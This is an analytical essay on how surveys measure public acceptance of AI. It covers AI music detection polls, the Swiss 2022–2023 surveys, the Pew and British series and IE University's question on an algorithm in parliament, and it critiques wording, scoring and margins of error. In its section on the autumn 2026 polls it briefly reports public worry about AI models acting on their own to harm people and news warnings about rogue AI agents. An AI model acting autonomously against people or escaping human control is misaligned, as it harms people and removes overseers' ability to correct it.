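All these ratings depend on people knowing, or thinking they know, who made the work, but people often don't know. In Deezer's 2025 poll, Ipsos played people three tracks, two by AI and one by human musicians, and asked which were fully AI-generated. Deezer announced that 97% couldn't tell the difference.

The 97% failure figure counts anyone who didn't get all three tracks right. Someone guessing at random would get all three right one time in eight, so 87.5% of people would fail by guessing alone. A success rate of 3% is worse than guessing, which suggests that the chosen tracks misled people or that many gave no firm answer. The test does show that listeners can't reliably spot AI music, but the percentage depends as much on the scoring as on their ability. Deezer also has detection software to promote.

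In 2025 Flavio Figueiredo and colleagues played people pairs of songs, one of them AI-generated, and asked which was which. People were more reliable when the two songs were similar, and they often cited the vocals or technical flaws as reasons for their choice. Music generators have kept improving, so results like these go out of date quickly.

The results are similar for poems and paintings. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) asked 1,634 people whether poems were by famous poets or by ChatGPT imitating them, and 46.6% of the answers were right, slightly worse than chance. When the blogger Scott Alexander asked 11,000 readers to sort 50 pictures into human and AI work, the median score was 60%. Readers, including those who said they hated AI art, slightly preferred the AI pictures. Alexander's readers volunteered, and he chose the pictures, leaving out the most obvious AI ones, so the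 test shows what good AI images can do, not how people would judge average ones.

A person who says "I would never listen to AI music" is predicting something they may be unable to control, because they may not know when they are hearing it. In the summer of 2025, a band called the Velvet Sundown gained over a million monthly listeners on Spotify before its page described it as a synthetic music project. Being unable to identify AI work doesn't make an objection to it mistaken, just as someone can prefer handmade furniture without being able to pick it out.

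People's stated views can also differ from their behaviour when they know that an AI wrote something. Martin Abel and Reed Johnson asked ChatGPT for a short story in the style of the American author Jason Brown, and over 650 people read the first half. Half of the readers learned that an AI had written it, and the others believed Brown had. Those who knew about the AI found the story more predictable and less authentic, but they gave up just as much of their fee, and agreed to do just as much tedious transcription, to read the ending. Almost 40% of participants later said they would have paid less if an AI had written the story.

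Streaming data seem to offer a larger test, but fraud distorts them. Deezer said in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent, typically generated by bots to collect royalties. If that rate still held, people playing AI tracks would account for well under 1% of all streams.

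Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so most users are unlikely to come across them. Most new tracks by unknown humans also get hardly any plays. The low number of plays for AI music is therefore weak evidence that people reject it when they have a choice. A fairer comparison would be between new AI tracks and new tracks by unknown human musicians, with the same chance of being recommended. For a survey researcher, the share of users who turn on the filter would be even better, because turning it on is free and is a deliberate choice about AI.

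### Four questions instead of one

A survey on creative work should ask separately about making it, labelling it, paying for it and replacing the people who do it now. For music the questions might be:

| Subject | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Making | "Should companies be allowed to sell songs that an AI wrote and performed, with no human musicians?" |
| Labelling | "Should streaming services have to tell listeners when an AI wrote and performed a song?" |
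| Paying | "If an AI wrote and performed a song, should its owner earn more, less or the same per play as a human musician?" |
| Replacing | "A film company can hire a composer or use a cheaper AI. Is it acceptable for the company to use the AI instead?" |

The same person could answer yes, yes, less and no to these questions. Support for labels is a very poor measure of acceptance, because people who want to avoid AI music and people who just want to know what they are hearing will both say yes. The question about replacement is closest to those about other jobs, where some people object however good the machine is. It should specify who loses the work, since a hobbyist who makes a birthday song with an AI isn't replacing anyone.

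Creative work also raises the objection that many AI systems learned from artists' work without permission, which rarely comes up with loans or parole. In Deezer's poll, 73% thought it unethical for AI companies to use copyrighted material this way. A respondent who opposes AI pictures for that reason might accept them from a system trained only on licensed images. A split ballot can test this by adding "trained only on the work of artists who agreed and were paid" to half the questionnaires.

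Questions about whether people want AI creative work are better when respondents can experience the work. For music, they can hear an unlabeled clip, rate it and guess who made it, then learn the answer and say whether they would listen again. The clip has to come before the opinion questions, because someone who has just said that AI should never make music will listen for faults. Where the budget allows, the survey should also offer a real choice, such as a download of the song or a small payment, because Abel and Johnson's readers were harsher in what they said about AI work than in what they paid for it.

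## Measuring change after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. To find out whether it changed how willing people are to leave decisions to AI, researchers need comparable survey answers from before and after that date. Few exist, because many polls on AI began only after the release, and some older ones have since changed their questions or how they sort the answers.

### What has to stay the same

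A gap between two polls can have four sources:

measured change = change in opinion + change in the question + change in who answers + chance

A biased sample can still measure change accurately if the bias stays the same. Suppose a panel always has too many technology enthusiasts, who add 5 points to every acceptance figure. Subtracting one year's figure from the other removes the error. But if the enthusiasts add 5 points in the first year and only 2 in the second, acceptance will seem to fall by 3 points although nobody has changed their mind. For measuring change, keeping the wording, answer options, population and method the same therefore matters more than making any of them ideal.

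A British government survey changed which scores it counted as positive or negative between 2023 and 2024, so its published figures for the two years are not comparable. It asks people to rate AI's effect on society from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). *Public Attitudes to Data and AI*, from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, put the positive share at 14% in August 2023. A year later, *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, put it at 43%. Optimism had not tripled, because only scores of 8 to 10 counted as positive in 2023, while a 6 or a 7 was enough in 2024, as a footnote explains. The negative share also rose, from 25% to 33%, at least partly because a score of 4 now counted as negative. Recalculating the 2023 figures with the new cut-offs would have made the two years comparable.

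### The Swiss surveys

The closest thing to a before-and-after measurement of AI acceptance comes from Switzerland. For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Joachim Baumann and colleagues worked with the polling company gfs.bern, which surveyed 1,514 adults from 20 January to 12 February 2022 and a new sample of 1,488 from 26 July to 22 August 2023. The company set quotas for age, gender and language region, and weighted the answers by those traits plus education and political orientation.

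In both years, respondents first read a definition of AI as software that learns from data and can then make decisions or predictions. The examples included Siri, self-driving cars, Amazon's recommendations and facial recognition. Respondents were told to consider systems "in use today" and their obvious further developments, not film characters such as HAL 9000.

Respondents then considered seven decisions:

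- identifying fake news on a social network
- setting a liability insurance premium from someone's past claims
- granting a loan on the basis of credit history
- diagnosing a patient from medical data
- choosing whom to interview from their CVs
- ending a patient's therapy
- releasing a prisoner

For each one, they said how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make the decision, on a five-point scale with an extra "don't know" option. They also chose the best way to make it from four levels of control, running from AI alone to a person alone. The results, averaged over the seven decisions, were:

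| Question | Answer | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI acceptable? | Not acceptable at all | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| | Rather not acceptable | 23.4% | 22.0% |
| | Neutral | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| | Rather acceptable | 22.7% | 21.1% |
| | Definitely acceptable | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| | Don't know | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Who should decide? | AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| | AI, with a person checking | 30.0% | 26.1% |
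| | A person, with AI advice | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| | A person alone | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| | Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% |

The largest shifts were towards the strongest negative answers. The two negative answers together rose from 47% to 52%, and the two positive ones fell from 36% to 32%. On a 1-to-5 scale that leaves out "don't know", the average answer fell from about 2.77 to 2.60, roughly an eighth of a standard deviation.

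The change over the seventeen months between the surveys was small compared with the differences between decisions. In both years, the average of the men's and women's scores was about 0.6 points higher for diagnosing a patient than for ending a patient's therapy. That gap is more than three times as large as the change between the surveys.

Demand for a person alone rose by 7.5 points, more than any other answer in the table. It was highest where the individual had the most at stake. In 2023 about 40% wanted only people involved in diagnosis, hiring, therapy and prisoner release. Demand also rose for more routine decisions. On a scale from 1 (AI alone) to 4 (a person alone), the average rose from 2.33 to 2.58 for insurance premiums and from 2.55 to 2.81 for loans. Two-thirds of answers in 2023 still favoured some combination of a person and AI. In hiring, the share who wanted AI to decide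 with a person checking rose slightly, from 17.7% to 20.1%.

In the caption of their main chart, Baumann and colleagues report that average acceptance fell significantly for four of the seven decisions, but in their text they say five. No table lists the seven tests. Four is probably right, because the caption describes the chart that marks the significant falls. Demand for human control rose significantly for five decisions, so they may have repeated that figure in the text by mistake. Or one decision may be borderline, with its significance depending on how they corrected for running several tests. Either way, average acceptance fell significantly for most of the seven decisions.

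### Which groups moved

Baumann's team concluded that gaps between groups had widened. Average acceptance of AI in medical diagnosis fell from 2.68 to 2.40 among people with only general education but barely changed among university graduates, from 2.97 to 2.92. It fell from 2.75 to 2.33 among French speakers and from 2.76 to 2.63 among German speakers. Among women it fell from 2.57 to 2.32, and among men from 2.94 to 2.80.

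The researchers analysed each year separately, so their significance tests show whether a gap existed in that year and not whether it had grown. Testing for growth means comparing the two gaps. Their variances add, so if the standard errors are *s*₁ and *s*₂, the margin of error for the growth is 1.96 × √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²). Applied to the gaps that the researchers emphasise, this gives:

| Less accepting group | Decision | Gap in 2022 | Gap in 2023 | Growth | Margin of error |
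|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General education (against university) | Loan | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| | Insurance premium | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| | Medical diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| French speakers (against German) | Medical diagnosis | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| | Ending therapy | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Women (against men) | Medical diagnosis | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
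| | Ending therapy | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Only the education gap on loans reaches its margin of error, and rounding could put it just above or below. All seven gaps grew, which suggests some real change, but they are the ones that stood out among at least 21 comparisons. Other gaps shrank, including the gender gap on hiring, which fell from 0.12 to 0.05. In 2022 people aged 40 to 64 were clearly less accepting than people under 40, but by 2023 that difference had almost disappeared.

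The evidence is firmer on who should make medical decisions. The share who wanted a person alone to decide on ending therapy rose from 30% to 56% among French speakers, but only from 28% to 32% among German speakers. On the four-point control scale, the language gap grew by 0.34 for that decision and by 0.30 for diagnosis, both well outside their margins of error of about 0.2. The two language regions moved apart on medical decisions, and the education and gender gaps may have widened.

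### Whether ChatGPT caused the fall

Swiss answers to the same questions were less favourable in the summer of 2023 than in early 2022. The researchers write that the generative AI boom "is associated with" the decline, but they acknowledge that their study does not identify the cause.

Because the two samples contain different people, the study shows only the net change. The 7.5-point rise in demand for a person alone could mean that 7.5% of the public adopted that view and nobody abandoned it, or that 20% adopted it and 12.5% abandoned it. The samples may also have differed in ways that weighting cannot correct. Of those who did not drop out, 13.6% failed an attention check in 2022 and 7.7% in 2023. The study excluded them, but the check probably missed more careless people in 2022. If those it missed answered at random and made up an extra 6% of the 2022 sample, they would have raised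 average acceptance that year by only about 0.02 points. Careless people who tend to agree with everything could have raised it by more.

The study also has no comparison group, since ChatGPT reached the whole of Switzerland at once. Asking in both years about something unrelated to AI, such as genetically modified crops, would have partly made up for this. If acceptance of those crops had also fallen, the more likely explanation would be that people had become more negative about technology or institutions in general.

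Other events in those seventeen months may also have affected the answers. The first survey ended days before Switzerland lifted most of its pandemic restrictions and Russia invaded Ukraine. In March 2023, Switzerland's second-largest bank, Credit Suisse, collapsed and its rival UBS agreed to buy it. Men's acceptance fell significantly only for the loan decision, and anger at banks is at least as plausible an explanation for that as ChatGPT.

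With surveys from only two dates, it is impossible to tell a sudden drop from a slow decline that began earlier. A third survey in, say, 2020 would have shown whether acceptance was already falling before ChatGPT.

Respondents may also have understood the unchanged definition differently in the two surveys. Systems "in use today" included a chatbot that could write an essay in August 2023, but not in January 2022. In the second survey, 96% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it. None of the seven decisions involves generating text, and most had been possible with older software for years, so if ChatGPT lowered acceptance, it did so by changing what people thought of AI in general.

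French and German speakers in Switzerland got the same product at the same time but reacted differently. Baumann and colleagues suggest this is because the media had covered AI differently in the two languages. They found that the share of Swiss news articles mentioning AI roughly tripled during the boom, but they did not analyse the articles' content.

These findings come from Switzerland, a wealthy country with good public services. Surveys from other countries can help, but they asked different questions.

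### Longer series in the United States and Britain

Pew Research Center's question about whether the growing use of AI leaves people more excited or more concerned has the advantage of many dates. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the fieldwork for the first survey with the current wording ran from 12 to 18 December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, when few people had used it. The third survey in the series took place from 31 July to 6 August 2023, overlapping with the second Swiss one. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks down the "more concerned" share by age:

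| Age | Dec 2022 | Aug 2023 | Aug 2024 | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

In the United States, the share of people more concerned than excited rose by 14 points in less than eight months and has hardly changed since. Most of that rise was matched by a fall in the share who felt both equally, from 46% to 36%. The "more excited" share fell from 15% to 10% and is now 9%. Because the rise was so quick, its timing supports an effect of ChatGPT more strongly than the Swiss study alone does. The timing also fits an effect of the worried headlines that came with ChatGPT.

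The national figure has been flat since 2023, but concern rose by a further 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. The older group moved to the middle rather than becoming enthusiastic. Only 8% of them were more excited than concerned in 2026, compared with 7% in 2023.

Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) reports a British survey of over 4,000 adults in November 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, on how beneficial and how concerning they found particular uses of AI. Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports a second survey of 3,513 people in October and November 2024, which covered six of the same uses.

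Concern rose for all six uses, while perceived benefit stayed about the same, apart from a slight rise for police use of facial recognition. Of the increases in concern that the institutes single out, the largest was for deciding who is eligible for welfare benefits, where the concerned share rose from 44% to 59%. The institutes also calculated a net score for each person by subtracting their concern from the benefit they saw. The average net score fell from 1.58 to 1.34 for detecting cancer risk in a scan and from 1.23 to 1.17 for facial recognition. For robotic care assistants, it fell below zero, to −0.07.

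The report's summary says benefits outweighed concerns for five of the six uses in 2022 (all except driverless cars) but for only three in 2024. A later passage contradicts this, saying the welfare score was already negative in 2022. Anyone quoting the drop from five to three should check it against the published data.

The institutes call the comparison indicative, not conclusive. The first sample covered Great Britain and the second the whole United Kingdom. The second survey also deliberately included more people on low incomes and from ethnic minorities, using weights to compensate, and asked about fewer uses of AI. Both samples were randomly selected, however, unlike those in the two Swiss surveys. A person can also worry about AI in cancer screening and still want it, so "concerning" is not the opposite of "acceptable".

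The government's tracker allows a cleaner comparison on healthcare than on society as a whole. The share of British adults who expected AI to have a positive effect on healthcare was 57% in the summer of 2022, 51% in August 2023 and 52% in the summer of 2024, according to DSIT. Each wave had more than 4,000 online interviews, so the drop between 2022 and 2023 is too large to be chance. As in the Pew series, opinion worsened between 2022 and 2023 and then levelled off.

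### Series that moved the other way

Some answers became more favourable over the same period. The polling company Ipsos asks online samples in about thirty countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Stanford University's yearly AI Index reported in 2025 that agreement had risen from 52% in 2022 to 55% in 2024. Among previously sceptical countries, it rose by about 10 points in Germany and France, 8 in Britain and Canada, and 4 in the United States.

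In the same Ipsos surveys, the share who said that such products made them nervous rose by 13 points between 2022 and 2023, to 52%. Someone could therefore use Ipsos data to show either that the world was warming to AI or that it was becoming more afraid of it, and both are true. The British institutes similarly found that perceived benefits held steady while concern rose.

The Ipsos question is about products, and most people would think of something they can choose to buy. Someone who agrees that a translation app does more good than harm may still oppose letting an AI decide whether to release prisoners. In poorer countries, online samples also consist mainly of educated city dwellers.

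In their review, Dreksler and colleagues found mixed evidence on change. They also note that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States or Britain, but this doesn't show that acceptance is rising in China and India, since it may have been high from the start. IE University's yearly surveys in Europe can't show the direction of change either, because their questions have changed. Rising approval is easiest to find in questions about benefits, but a rise in acceptance of AI for a specific decision, measured with unchanged wording, would be more informative.

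### Familiarity or sharper concern

A common view in the technology industry is that people distrust AI because it is new and will accept it more as they get used to it. The rival view is that people see what could go wrong more clearly as they learn more about AI.

Use of AI has grown. Pew Research Center found that chatbot use among Americans was substantially higher in 2026 than in the summer of 2024, though it had reworded the question. About one in four American adults used chatbots daily in 2026. By late 2024, two-fifths of people in the United Kingdom had used a system like ChatGPT. Acceptance of AI has not always risen with use. In Switzerland it fell, and in the Reuters Institute's surveys comfort with news made entirely by AI stayed at 12% between 2024 and 2026 while weekly use of AI tools rose from 18% to 51%.

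Young Americans fit the familiarity view even less well. Most adults under 30 say they use chatbots, yet their concern has risen fastest since 2023. Pew Research Center reports that 73% of them thought in 2026 that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next two decades, up from 61% in 2024. Some may worry about their careers because they find chatbots so capable.

Comparing national trends in AI use and acceptance reveals little about how individuals' views changed. Users may have become more accepting while non-users became more hostile. Comparing users with non-users in one survey doesn't solve the problem, because people who already like AI are more likely to try it. Only an experiment that randomly assigns who uses AI can separate the effect of using it from the effect of already liking it.

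An American field experiment in early 2023 gave online workers either a human or an algorithm as their boss. Only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT at the time. The boss assigned each worker either a better-paid task that most wanted or a worse-paid one. Several days later, a seemingly unrelated employer asked the workers whether they would support using algorithms instead of people for decisions about parole, visas, food stamps and police patrols, among other things.

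Having an algorithm as a boss made no detectable difference to these views, even among workers it had denied the better task. The largest estimated effect was 0.010 on the researchers' standardised scale, with a margin of error of about 0.015. The workers had noticed the algorithm, since those it managed were less satisfied and put in less effort, but they didn't seem to connect that experience with how the government should award visas.

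Information did change workers' views. As part of the task, they read eight short expert comments about either AI or fashion. For some of the workers who read about AI, seven of the eight comments were positive. Their support for algorithms in public policy was 0.043 to 0.045 points higher than that of comparable workers who read about fashion, and the difference was still there four to seven days later. It is well above 0.025, which is roughly the largest effect of experience consistent with the data. Workers also revised their views when the information contradicted their earlier beliefs.

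This result makes it more plausible that acceptance fell in Switzerland mainly because of what people had read and heard about AI, and less because they had used it. More than half of the Swiss respondents had never tried ChatGPT by the second survey, and the sharpest fall was in one language region and not the other. Good news about AI could raise acceptance in the same way. The result doesn't fully support either view, though, because one task under an algorithm gives people much less experience than a year of daily chatbot use, and the workers on this platform are not typical of the public.

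In Britain, concern about using AI to assess eligibility for benefits rose by 15 points between 2022 and 2024, although awareness of this use barely changed and was only 18% in 2024. Most people therefore can't have been reacting to experience of such a system or to news about it. They probably applied a general view of AI to a use they were hearing about for the first time. Meanwhile, 63% thought that general-purpose chatbots, which many of them had used, were beneficial, and the average net score for chatbots was positive, at 0.38.

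Familiarity may make people accept the tool they use without making them accept a different AI in a government office. Kramer's experiments on kidney exchanges fit this, because the shift in answers hardly spread to other decisions. Eriksson's correlation between experience and acceptability was also across particular uses. None of these studies supports the expectation that people who like ChatGPT will welcome an automated benefits office.

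A researcher could test the two views directly by paying a random half of a representative sample to use an AI system for several months, then asking everyone about AI in general and about a specific decision it could make. Asking half of each group the same questions beforehand would show whether the first interview affected answers in the second.

### The polls of autumn 2026

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

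Twelve days later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected the reverse. In early October, a poll by the Associated Press and NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

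None of these figures continues the Swiss series or the acceptance questions in other surveys. The questions about pace concern how quickly companies build the technology, and people's answers need not match their views on whether an AI should read their scans or replace a human judge. The questions about harm concern what AI might do to the world or to daily life, and they name no task that it would take over.

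The gap between the Swiss and American results on human control doesn't mean that support for human decision-makers has tripled. In the Swiss surveys, a quarter of answers in 2023 favoured a person alone making the decision. In the American poll, 8 in 10 respondents wanted the government to keep AI under human control. "Human control" in the American question probably made people think of powerful systems that nobody can switch off, a subject much in the news that autumn after warnings about rogue AI agents. In that sense, an AI that refuses loans without any human review could be entirely under human control. The American respondents were also rating how important a goal is, and few people would call it unimportant.

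The three polls can't be combined into a trend. The AP-NORC poll asked people to judge the current pace and included "about right" as an option. The Quinnipiac poll asked them to choose among four courses of action for AI companies. In that poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The total, 77%, is 13 points higher than the share who said "too fast" a week later. Opinion probably didn't shift that much in a week. Asking what companies should do, and offering two options for slower development, is enough to explain the gap.

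Quinnipiac University Poll asked in both March and September 2026 whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the results changed little despite six months of alarming news. Pew's national figure had likewise stayed level for three years.

The newest Swiss figures are more than three years old. A new survey would have to ask about the same seven decisions, with the same answer options and a similar sample, to show whether acceptance there has fallen further or recovered. Half of the respondents should see the 2022 definition of AI word for word, and the other half a definition that mentions systems that can write, speak and act on a user's behalf.

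## A worked reading: did half of Europeans want AI in parliament?

In May 2021, news sites reported that most Europeans wanted to replace their lawmakers with AI. The source was the 2021 edition of *European Tech Insights*, in which 51% of Europeans favoured giving some of their national parliament's seats to an algorithm. This result makes a good worked example because IE University published the question wording, answer options and figures for each country, and asked related questions in other years.

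### What the question contained

IE University asked people how they would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving the seats to an AI algorithm. The algorithm would have access to the respondent's data "to maximise your interests".

The survey question combined two proposals, and one of them, cutting the number of politicians, can be popular without any algorithm. In September 2020, about 70% of Italian voters approved a cut in their parliament from 945 elected members to 600. Four months later, 59% of the Italians in the survey supported the combined proposal. Respondents who wanted fewer politicians but no algorithm could not answer accurately, nor could those who would welcome an algorithm but thought parliament was already too small.

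The question also describes the algorithm as working for "you", which is an odd benefit for a lawmaker to offer because parliaments exist partly to settle conflicts between people's interests. Hardly anybody would object to having a lawmaker work for them, and the question doesn't mention what happens when their interests conflict with a neighbour's. The clause about data probably put some people off, so the wording as a whole could have pushed support up or down.

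Finally, the question gives no number of seats for the algorithm. The other members could always outvote it if it held five seats in a chamber of 600, but giving it 300 would amount to a new form of government. Supporters may have had either in mind.

### What the 51% is made of

Only 16% of Europeans were strongly in favour, and 35% were somewhat in favour. About a quarter were strongly against, so more people with strong views opposed the idea than supported it.

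The question about AI in parliament had no neutral or "don't know" option. Eight other questions in the same survey offered "I don't know", and between 11% and 41% of Europeans chose it. The share was lowest for voting by smartphone and highest for whether Europe should side with the United States or China. Giving seats to an algorithm is a less familiar idea than either. If 11% had chosen "I don't know", half from each side, support would have been 45%, and if 20% had, it would have been 41%.

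The national figures differ widely:

| Country | Strongly in favour | Somewhat in favour | Total in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 34% | 32% | 66% |
| Italy | 29% | 30% | 59% |
| Estonia | 10% | 46% | 56% |
| Poland | 20% | 35% | 55% |
| France | 18% | 34% | 52% |
| Sweden | 10% | 37% | 47% |
| Germany | 15% | 31% | 46% |
| Netherlands | 6% | 38% | 44% |
| United Kingdom | 4% | 27% | 31% |
| *China* | 15% | 60% | 75% |
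| *United States* | 8% | 32% | 40% |

China has the highest total, but a smaller share of its respondents were strongly in favour than in Poland or France.

If IE University divided its 2,769 respondents evenly among the 11 countries, each had about 250, so a national figure could be off by roughly 6 points even under random sampling. If support were the same in nine countries, chance alone would spread their results over about 9 points. The 35-point gap between Spain and the UK is real, at least among panel members, but the order of Estonia, Poland and France could be due to chance. Only Spain, Italy and the UK differ from an even split by clearly more than 6 points.

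The margin of error for the nine European countries together is about 2 points, so the true share behind the reported 51% could be below half. The average also depends on how the countries are weighted. IE University's 51% is close to the simple average of the nine national figures, in which Estonia, with 1.3 million people, counts as much as Germany, with 83 million. Weighting the countries by population gives just under 50%, but the published figures are rounded, so the exact result could be on either side of half. Leaving out the UK raises the simple average to 53%.

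### The same people on other decisions

The same survey made people choose between a human and an AI for five personal matters, after telling them that AI's accuracy is "often surpassing humans", which is an argument for choosing the AI. Even so, only 33% of Europeans chose the AI for a work visa, 30% for welfare payments and 25% for a mortgage. Between 12% and 20% chose it for a medical diagnosis and for bail.

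In every country, support for the algorithm in parliament was higher than the share choosing AI for any of these decisions. In Spain, 66% supported the algorithm in parliament, while 41% chose an AI for welfare payments and 37% for a visa. Because the same people answered both sets of questions, at least 31% of Europeans in the survey (51% minus 20%) must have favoured an algorithm that would vote on their country's bail laws but wanted a human to decide on their own bail.

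Part of the gap comes from the question format. A person who would accept either a human or an AI has to pick one when offered two options, and many such people probably pick the human. They can still say they are "somewhat in favour" of the algorithm, because that means rejecting only some unnamed politicians. The algorithm would also share power with the remaining members of parliament, while an AI that decides on a visa might decide alone. These figures make it hard to read the 51% as general enthusiasm for AI.

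### The other editions

IE University's *European Tech Insights 2019* asked how people felt about letting an AI make important decisions about running their country, and reported that 25% were somewhat or totally in favour. But the figures for its eight countries average 29%, with or without weighting by population. One possible explanation is that the 25% is a share of all respondents, while the national figures leave out people who gave no answer. In the same survey, 14.5% gave no answer to a question about robots doing most human work, and a similar share on the AI question would lower 29% to 25%.

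That edition also gave a margin of error of 3 percentage points for its target of 300 people per country, but the margin for a random sample of 300 is nearly 6 points.

IE University's *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024) asked people to imagine an app that uses data on their political opinions to suggest candidates, then asked whether they would trust it to vote for them. Of those who answered, 21.2% said yes. This figure excludes "don't know" responses, so the share of all respondents would be lower.

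The 2025 question about a flawless AI boss was a forced choice, like the 2021 question. IE University reported that 9.7% chose the AI.

The rise from 25% to 51% and the fall to 21% and then 10% do not show a trend, because the surveys did not keep the same question, answer options and kind of sample. The questions concerned national decisions, seats in parliament, a voting app and a manager. Respondents rated how much they were in favour in 2019 and 2021, said whether they would trust an app in 2024, and chose between two bosses in 2025. The 2019 respondents came from SurveyMonkey's panel, and the later ones from Netquest and its affiliates.

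Six countries appear in the 2019, 2021 and 2024 editions, and their order shows how much the question matters:

| Country | 2019: AI makes important national decisions | 2021: algorithm gets some seats | 2024: app votes for you |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 43% | 44% | 30.2% |
| Germany | 31% | 46% | 21.0% |
| United Kingdom | 31% | 31% | 7.0% |
| Italy | 28% | 59% | 16.4% |
| Spain | 26% | 66% | 10.5% |
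| France | 25% | 52% | 13.4% |

The Netherlands ranks first in 2019 and 2024 but fifth in 2021, when Spain leads. If Spaniards were consistently keener than the Dutch on AI in politics, Spain should have ranked above the Netherlands in the other two years too. It is much more likely that something in the 2021 question appealed to Spaniards, Italians and the French than that Spanish opinion rose 40 points in two years and then fell more than 50 in the next three.

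Support for AI making the same decision can appear to rise or fall, depending on which answers are counted. In 2021, 30% of Europeans chose an AI over a human for decisions on their welfare payments. In 2024, 12.4% were comfortable with a fully automatic AI deciding who gets welfare and how much, 46.2% were comfortable if a human supervised it, and 41.4% were against. Someone could report that support nearly doubled, to 58.6%, by counting both comfortable groups, or that it more than halved, to 12.4%, by counting only the first. The visa figures can be read in the same two ways. In 2021, 33% chose the AI, and in 2024, 9.8% were comfortable with a fully automatic one and 39.6% with a supervised one.

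The questions about medical diagnosis also differed between the two years. In 2021, respondents chose who should make the decision. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2023* (2023) instead asked them to imagine a doctor and an AI giving different diagnoses, and 18% said they would trust the AI more.

IE University did repeat one question, about whether governments should limit automation by law to save jobs. The share saying yes rose from 58% in 2022 to 68% in 2023 and 69.4% in 2024. The 2023 edition described the first rise as a spike of 18%, which is the relative increase, but a reader could easily mistake it for 18 percentage points when the actual change was 10. The question is missing from the 2025 edition. IE University described that year's findings as signs of "growing distrust of automation", although the questions about AI were new that year.

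### What the 2021 result may still mean

The 51% still reflects some real opinion. Some national results are too lopsided to consist only of made-up answers, since at least 38% of Britons must really have leaned against the idea and at least 32% of Spaniards in favour of it. One respondent in six chose "strongly in favour", even though a milder answer was available and the idea involved giving a machine their data.

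The strongest defence of the result is that it measured distrust of politicians. Oscar Jonsson, academic director of the IE University centre that ran the survey, took this view in a CNBC story republished by NBC Washington. He cited a decades-long decline in belief in democracy and said the result was unsurprising given how few people know their member of parliament. His colleague Diego Rubio had also linked the 2019 result to growing mistrust of governments and politicians.

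Several findings fit this explanation. Europeans in the 2021 survey ranked ending corruption as the most important step towards improving their belief in democracy. The 2021 question was also the only one of the three in the table to mention parliamentarians. Support was highest in Spain and Italy, and in the Eurobarometer surveys of that period, people in Spain trusted their parliament far less than people in the Netherlands or Sweden did. People may also be more willing to replace someone distant from their daily lives, which would help to explain the 2025 result. Most people know their boss, and losing a human boss would change every working day, while few would notice a change in who represents them.

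The interviews also took place at a bad time for politicians, from 1 to 18 January 2021 (IE University, *European Tech Insights 2021 Part One*, 2021). In those weeks a mob stormed the US Capitol, Estonia's prime minister resigned over a corruption investigation, and the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which officials had wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. The Dutch tax authority had used a risk-scoring algorithm to help pick out suspects, so the Dutch had recent reasons to distrust both politicians and software.

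The explanation doesn't easily account for the UK and the United States, where many people were fed up with their politicians, yet 69% and 60% opposed the algorithm. Perhaps Britons and Americans feel contempt for the people in parliament or Congress but are still attached to the institution, or perhaps they are warier of the technology. China's 75% support is even harder to interpret, because voters there don't directly elect the national legislature and criticising it can be risky.

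Some 60% of Europeans aged 25 to 34 were in favour, but a majority of those over 55 were against. This difference doesn't settle the question either, because younger people may be less attached to parliament, more comfortable with AI or less worried about their data. The survey's evidence on whether they worry less about data is mixed. Under-25s were the most willing to share health data, but a majority of people under 45 opposed facial recognition in daily life, while over-65s were in favour.

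A follow-up could test the explanation with a split ballot that varies who gets the freed seats in the 2021 question. Each respondent would see one of four versions, with the seats going to an AI algorithm, citizens drawn by lot, independent experts or nobody. All four would offer a neutral answer and "don't know", and none would promise to maximise anyone's interests.

If citizens drawn by lot won about as much support as the algorithm, support for the algorithm would mostly reflect a wish for anyone but politicians. If simply abolishing the seats did as well, the appeal would be a smaller parliament. The result would show that people wanted AI in particular only if the algorithm clearly beat the other three options. A European sample as big as the one in 2021 would put about 570 people in each group. The margin of error for the difference between two groups would then be about 6 points,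 which is small enough to tell these outcomes apart unless they are close.

Asking about trust in parliament at the end of the questionnaire would add a second test. If distrust explains the answers, support for the algorithm, the citizens and the experts should all be concentrated among people with low trust.

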